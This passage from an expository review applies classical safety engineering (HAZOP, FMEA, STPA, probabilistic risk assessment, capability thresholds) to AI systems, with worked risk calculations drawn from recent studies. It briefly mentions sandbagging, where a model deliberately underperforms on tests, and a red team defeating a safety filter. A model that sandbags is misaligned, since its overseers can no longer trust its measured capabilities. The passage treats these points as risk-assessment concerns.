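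In his theory the effects multiply. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and a model 50. If they work separately and their misses are independent, she finds 35 of the 50 hazards the model missed, and together they find 85. If she instead starts from the model's draft, and each of the four effects multiplies her detection rate by 0.8, she finds only 29 per cent of the hazards the model missed (0.7 × 0.8⁴). The total is then 64, fewer than she would have found without the model. She would need to find at least 20 of the 50 hazards the model missed to do as well as she would alone.

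Experiments confirm that people defer to machines, though to varying degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no such bias, all of experts working on tasks from their own field. Three more studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak bias. Much of the stronger evidence of bias came from paid online workers with little reason to be careful.

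Experienced safety engineers may therefore be less swayed by a bad draft than Siddique fears. But Hong and colleagues intend their method for developers without safety training, who have less expertise to rely on. Even experts may also find it harder to notice hazards the draft omits than to catch wrong suggestions.

The order of work matters as well. Siddique compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Order of work | Remaining danger |
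|---|---|---|
| Review | The model drafts and the engineer corrects | All four effects |
| Separate analyses | Both work alone, then a lead engineer merges the results | Managers may still cut the time |
| Engineer first | The engineer finishes an analysis, then the model looks for gaps | She may drop hazards that the model does not support |
| Clerical help | The engineer analyses, the model formats and cross-references | Safety judgements may slip into the clerical tasks |

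Reviewing a draft saves the most labour but exposes the engineer to all four effects. If she works first or separately, she still has to do a full analysis, so the company identifies more hazards but doesn't save time. Vendors who promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent presumably expect engineers to review drafts.

The drafting tool can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to such tools and lists hazards including invented safety standards, constraints too vague to test, and reports that someone emails before resolving their errors. The paper's own tool creates an empty slot for each of the four ways a command could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or justify leaving it out. This prevents gaps for the commands on the list, but the model also writes that list. If it omits a controller with three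 commands, the table lacks twelve slots and still looks complete.

### Whether the products are safer

None of these studies shows that teams using the methods release safer products than teams that do not. They record opinions or compare a model's worksheet with an expert's, and none tracks products in use. Rismani and colleagues say that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They also note that regulation and organisations changed when those industries adopted it, so the improvement cannot be credited to hazard tables alone. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who doubt that some of the techniques are useful even in conventional engineering, where companies often use them because rules require it.

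Accidents are too rare for a simple trial, but researchers could plant faults in an ML pipeline and count how many each team finds. If teams normally find half of the faults and those using a method find 70 per cent, a trial would need about 90 planted faults in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten faults per team, each group would need about nine teams, or more if some teams are better than others. The trial would not show whether teams repair the faults they find. One of Rismani and colleagues' participants said that some repairs take months or even years, and which ones happen depends on the product team's priorities.

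## Hazard analysis for general-purpose models

The hiking chatbot that Hong and colleagues analysed had a purpose and recognisable users, but the language model inside it did not. People use such models to write software, draft contracts and practise Spanish. Hazard analysis normally begins with a list of a system's uses, and no developer can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

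### The missing first step

Engineers can estimate the risk of a vehicle missing a stop sign because they know how often it meets such signs, how fast it travels and who might be in the way. A model that generates text or images has no comparable setting until someone builds it into a product. If a language model gives the wrong dose of a drug, the mistake could be fatal on a hospital ward but is harmless in a novel. The developer can measure how often the model makes such mistakes but cannot determine how severe they are.

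*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Records of past incidents help only partly, because many databases depend on voluntary reports and so may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or most severe ones.

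It is also unclear who should do the analysis. An ISO/IEC standard on AI management distinguishes organisations that produce AI from those that provide it and those that use it. But some companies have more than one of these roles, and a customer who retrains a model becomes partly its producer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list what a product depends on, or to say who is responsible where one company's part meets another's. A hazard at such a point can go unexamined because each company expects the other to deal with it.

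### What the developer and the hospital can each find out

Suppose a hospital adopts a general-purpose language model to summarise patients' records for its doctors. The hospital can carry out a nearly ordinary hazard analysis because it knows who will read the summaries and which decisions they will inform. The HAZOP guide words work well here. Analysts can use "part of" to consider a summary that leaves out an allergy, "other than" for one that includes another patient's diagnosis, and "late" for one written before that morning's blood test.

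The hospital can also estimate the risk. Suppose the model writes 40,000 summaries a year, 4,000 of them for patients with a recorded drug allergy, and leaves out the allergy in 1 per cent of those, or 40 a year. If a doctor then prescribes the drug in one in 20 of these cases, two patients a year are in danger. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions against the full record and stops nine in ten of these errors would reduce this to one patient every five years. If the pharmacist reads only the summary, the check stops none of them.

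The hospital could estimate each of these numbers from its own records. The developer could measure only the 1 per cent, and only on records that resemble the hospital's. But the developer can look for hazards that no single customer would investigate. The hospital has no reason to test whether its summariser can find security flaws in software, even though the same model might help a criminal find them.

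| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with access | Doctors on its wards |
| Typical hazard | The model helps someone attack a computer network | A summary leaves out an allergy |
| What it can measure | Abilities and error rates on test tasks | Omissions in real records, and how often staff notice them |
| What it lacks | The setting that determines severity | Knowledge of the training data and of planned updates |

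The two analyses have to connect. In AMLAS, the safety argument for a learned component explicitly states the assumption that the vehicle's engineers have given the component the right safety requirements. A developer could similarly publish its assumptions about use, such as the length of the longest document on which it tested summaries. If it tested documents of up to 20 pages and the hospital's records run to 200, the hospital knows that it must do its own tests. The hospital also needs notice of each new version, because an update could change the 1 per cent figure.

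If regulators treat the summariser as a medical device, its manufacturer gets no help from ISO's guidance on machine learning, which excludes large language models.

### Six analyses of an image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) examined whether FMEA and STPA are useful to people who know little about a model's internals. They studied text-to-image models, interviewing eight people who had worked on them and holding workshops with 15 artists who used them. They then applied both techniques, unaltered, to three cases: preparing the training data, a product that combines the model with filters for prompts and images, and a filmmaker's use of that product to show ideas to a client. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

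| Part analysed | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe commands (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

The FMEA for the training data listed functions in six rows, such as removing sensitive records, sexual images and non-English text. Each filter could remove too little, remove too much or not work at all. Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical consequences. In one, the language filter mistakes new English words for foreign ones and deletes them. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups may find that the model cannot depict what they describe. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this failure discussed elsewhere.

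The STPA also found the deleted words. Because it included the people who set the filters, it showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. In the combined product, it showed that the product team never saw the image filter's results and could therefore set the wrong limits on the model. The FMEA missed these problems because its rows were filters and models instead of teams. However, the STPA did not prioritize its 47 unsafe commands.

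The FMEA produced a ranking using scoring scales from the car industry, but its entries were not always a sound basis for one. In one published row, the filmmaker selects an image that could harm the audience, but the stated effect is the filmmaker's dissatisfaction with the images. A team that scored the severity of that effect would overlook the harm to the audience.

The comparison between the techniques is weak because the same person led the work on both and could carry ideas from one to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their findings against published literature rather than failures in a working product. They also left out the model's architecture, which they found hard to divide into components or to draw as a control structure, a difficulty that also arises with a road-sign detector.

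Even this study needed an intended use, so Rismani and colleagues invented the filmmaker and the client before they analysed how anyone would use the product. They also note that a harmful image may not be a failure, because some artists mean to provoke. The developer usually does not know the artist's purpose, and so cannot tell whether the image is a failure.

### Expert judgement in place of failure statistics

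Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely a chain of events is to damage a reactor's core. They diagram the possible chains and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and nobody has observed most of the catastrophes that worry its developers.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the chains of events used in classical risk assessment but replaces the failure rates with expert judgement. An assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each entry at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. The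 assessor has to consider harm from both competence (the model succeeds at something dangerous) and incompetence (it fails at something useful).

The assessor then writes each scenario as a series of steps and estimates their probabilities. A simple case has three:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm follows, given the misuse)

The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands. The highest runs from one in ten to even odds, and the lowest is below one in a trillion. Severity goes into one of six bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Unlike FMEA's occurrence scores, the likelihood bands refer to actual probabilities, so it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of the steps.

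The products are still very uncertain. Suppose experts put the first probability between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01. Their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the experts' errors were independent, some would cancel out, but experts who have read the same papers may all err in the same direction.

Tests can narrow the estimate for a step, but they rarely measure the quantity used in the formula. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) that gets past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts. They would treat this as partial evidence for one step. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, of succeeding at least once. To use the 30 per cent figure, the assessor therefore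 has to guess how many times attackers will try.

Another problem is that the method's summary shows only the highest risk level of any scenario. This keeps a serious scenario from being averaged away, but it also makes the result depend on how many scenarios a team writes. A team that writes 200 is more likely to include a high-risk one than a team that writes 20, so a hurried assessment can make the same model look safer. The summary also doesn't account for how risks add up. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, there is nearly a one in 100 chance that at least one will occur, but the summary would show the level for one in 1,000.

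Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the estimates are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible. They argue that the estimates are still better than unexamined intuition, and that they would rather have a mediocre answer to the right question than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a reasonable defence of using the estimates to decide which scenarios deserve more work, since anyone can read the recorded assumptions and dispute a step. It does not justify treating a model at level 5 as safer than another at level 6, unless different teams have been shown to reach similar levels for the same model. Wisakanto and colleagues leave testing that consistency to future studies, and their first user tests used an early version of the workbook.

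### Capability tests in place of failure statistics

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, apply the full classical risk management process to frontier AI. The developer first lists known risks from the literature. Testers then explore the model without a fixed list, looking for risks the literature missed. For example, a model that can read very long documents may give dangerous biological advice using papers the user supplies, even if its training data contained no such material.

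The next step is to set a risk tolerance, which is a limit on the probability of a stated harm within a stated time. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set this limit, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic aircraft failures. In February 2025 they found no AI developer that had explicitly set its own limit.

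A developer cannot observe an annual probability of sabotage during training, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, usually a capability test score, is a proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. For a given tolerance and capability score, the scenario determines how strong the safeguards must be.

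A fictional example from Campos and colleagues uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. Anyone with access to the model can measure its score. But the risk estimate also depends on experts who judge how much a model with that score would help real criminals, so the test score makes the calculation look more exact than it is. The researchers propose structured surveys to collect these judgements, and admit that such links between capability and risk remain difficult to establish.

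The score also depends on how the test is run. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt. It scores 50 per cent, below the threshold, if the testers allow one attempt, and 75 per cent, above it, if they allow two independent attempts. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests often give models fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have, and that small changes in the prompt can alter the results.

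Campos and colleagues therefore want tests that establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that tests can establish only a lower limit, because a model may have abilities that the tests fail to draw out. The second view is safer to plan by. A developer that accepts it would act well before the measured score reached 60 per cent, though choosing the margin takes further judgement.

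Whoever sets a tolerance also has to state whose risk it limits. If ten developers each accept an independent 1 per cent annual chance of causing the same disaster, the annual chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society will accept, so somebody would have to divide it among the developers.

### Thresholds on capability or on risk

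Leading developers mostly use capability scores without setting a risk tolerance. According to Ziosi and colleagues' April 2026 review, which cites the companies' 2025 documents, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for more safeguards. The thresholds concern abilities such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, or automating AI research. OpenAI also considers tendencies such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Meta and OpenAI connect their thresholds to general harm scenarios, but this mainly shows that the harm is possible.

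Older industries set limits on the risk itself. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Setting thresholds on capability has good practical justifications. A developer can test a model before anyone has deployed it, when there is no intended use from which to calculate a risk. The developer can also use the known relation between computing power and performance to predict when a future model will cross a threshold, and prepare safeguards in time. Two laboratories using the same test procedure should get similar scores, whereas two groups of experts may disagree a thousandfold about the chance of a catastrophe. A developer under commercial pressure would also find it easier to lower its risk estimate than its test scores.

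Integrity levels are a partial precedent for capability thresholds. Like a capability threshold, an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) does not account for how often the function will fail. However, an ASIL does reflect how often the hazardous situation arises and whether people can avoid the harm, which a capability threshold does not.

This omission can make the less risky of two models appear riskier. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use AI to attack companies. The first model is above the threshold and gives each attacker who gains access a 2 per cent chance of success, but access controls stop all but ten of them. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year. The second model is just below the threshold and gives each attacker only a 1 per cent chance, but anyone can download it, so the expected number is 10 a year. The threshold requires further safeguards for the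 first model, although the second would be expected to lead to 50 times as many successful attacks.

Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are hard to justify or adjust when no scenario connects them to a harm. They also doubt that capability thresholds suit risks that a performance test does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Many developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. The risk can then rise in small steps, as it can when medical updates are judged only against the last version. Five successive increases of 10 per cent raise it by 61 per cent.

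Thresholds on dangerous abilities also do not cover harm from incompetence. The hospital's summariser endangers patients because it is not good enough at reading records. A model could stay below every threshold for weapons and hacking and still leave out 40 allergies a year. A more capable model might cross one of those thresholds but would probably leave out fewer allergies.

Developers could keep capability tests as an early warning without treating them as estimates of risk. Next to each threshold, they could publish the scenario behind it, the assumed number of attackers, those attackers' access and the resulting probability of harm. Outsiders could then challenge the assumptions, and developers would have to revise the estimate when they made a model available for download, even if its test score had not changed.
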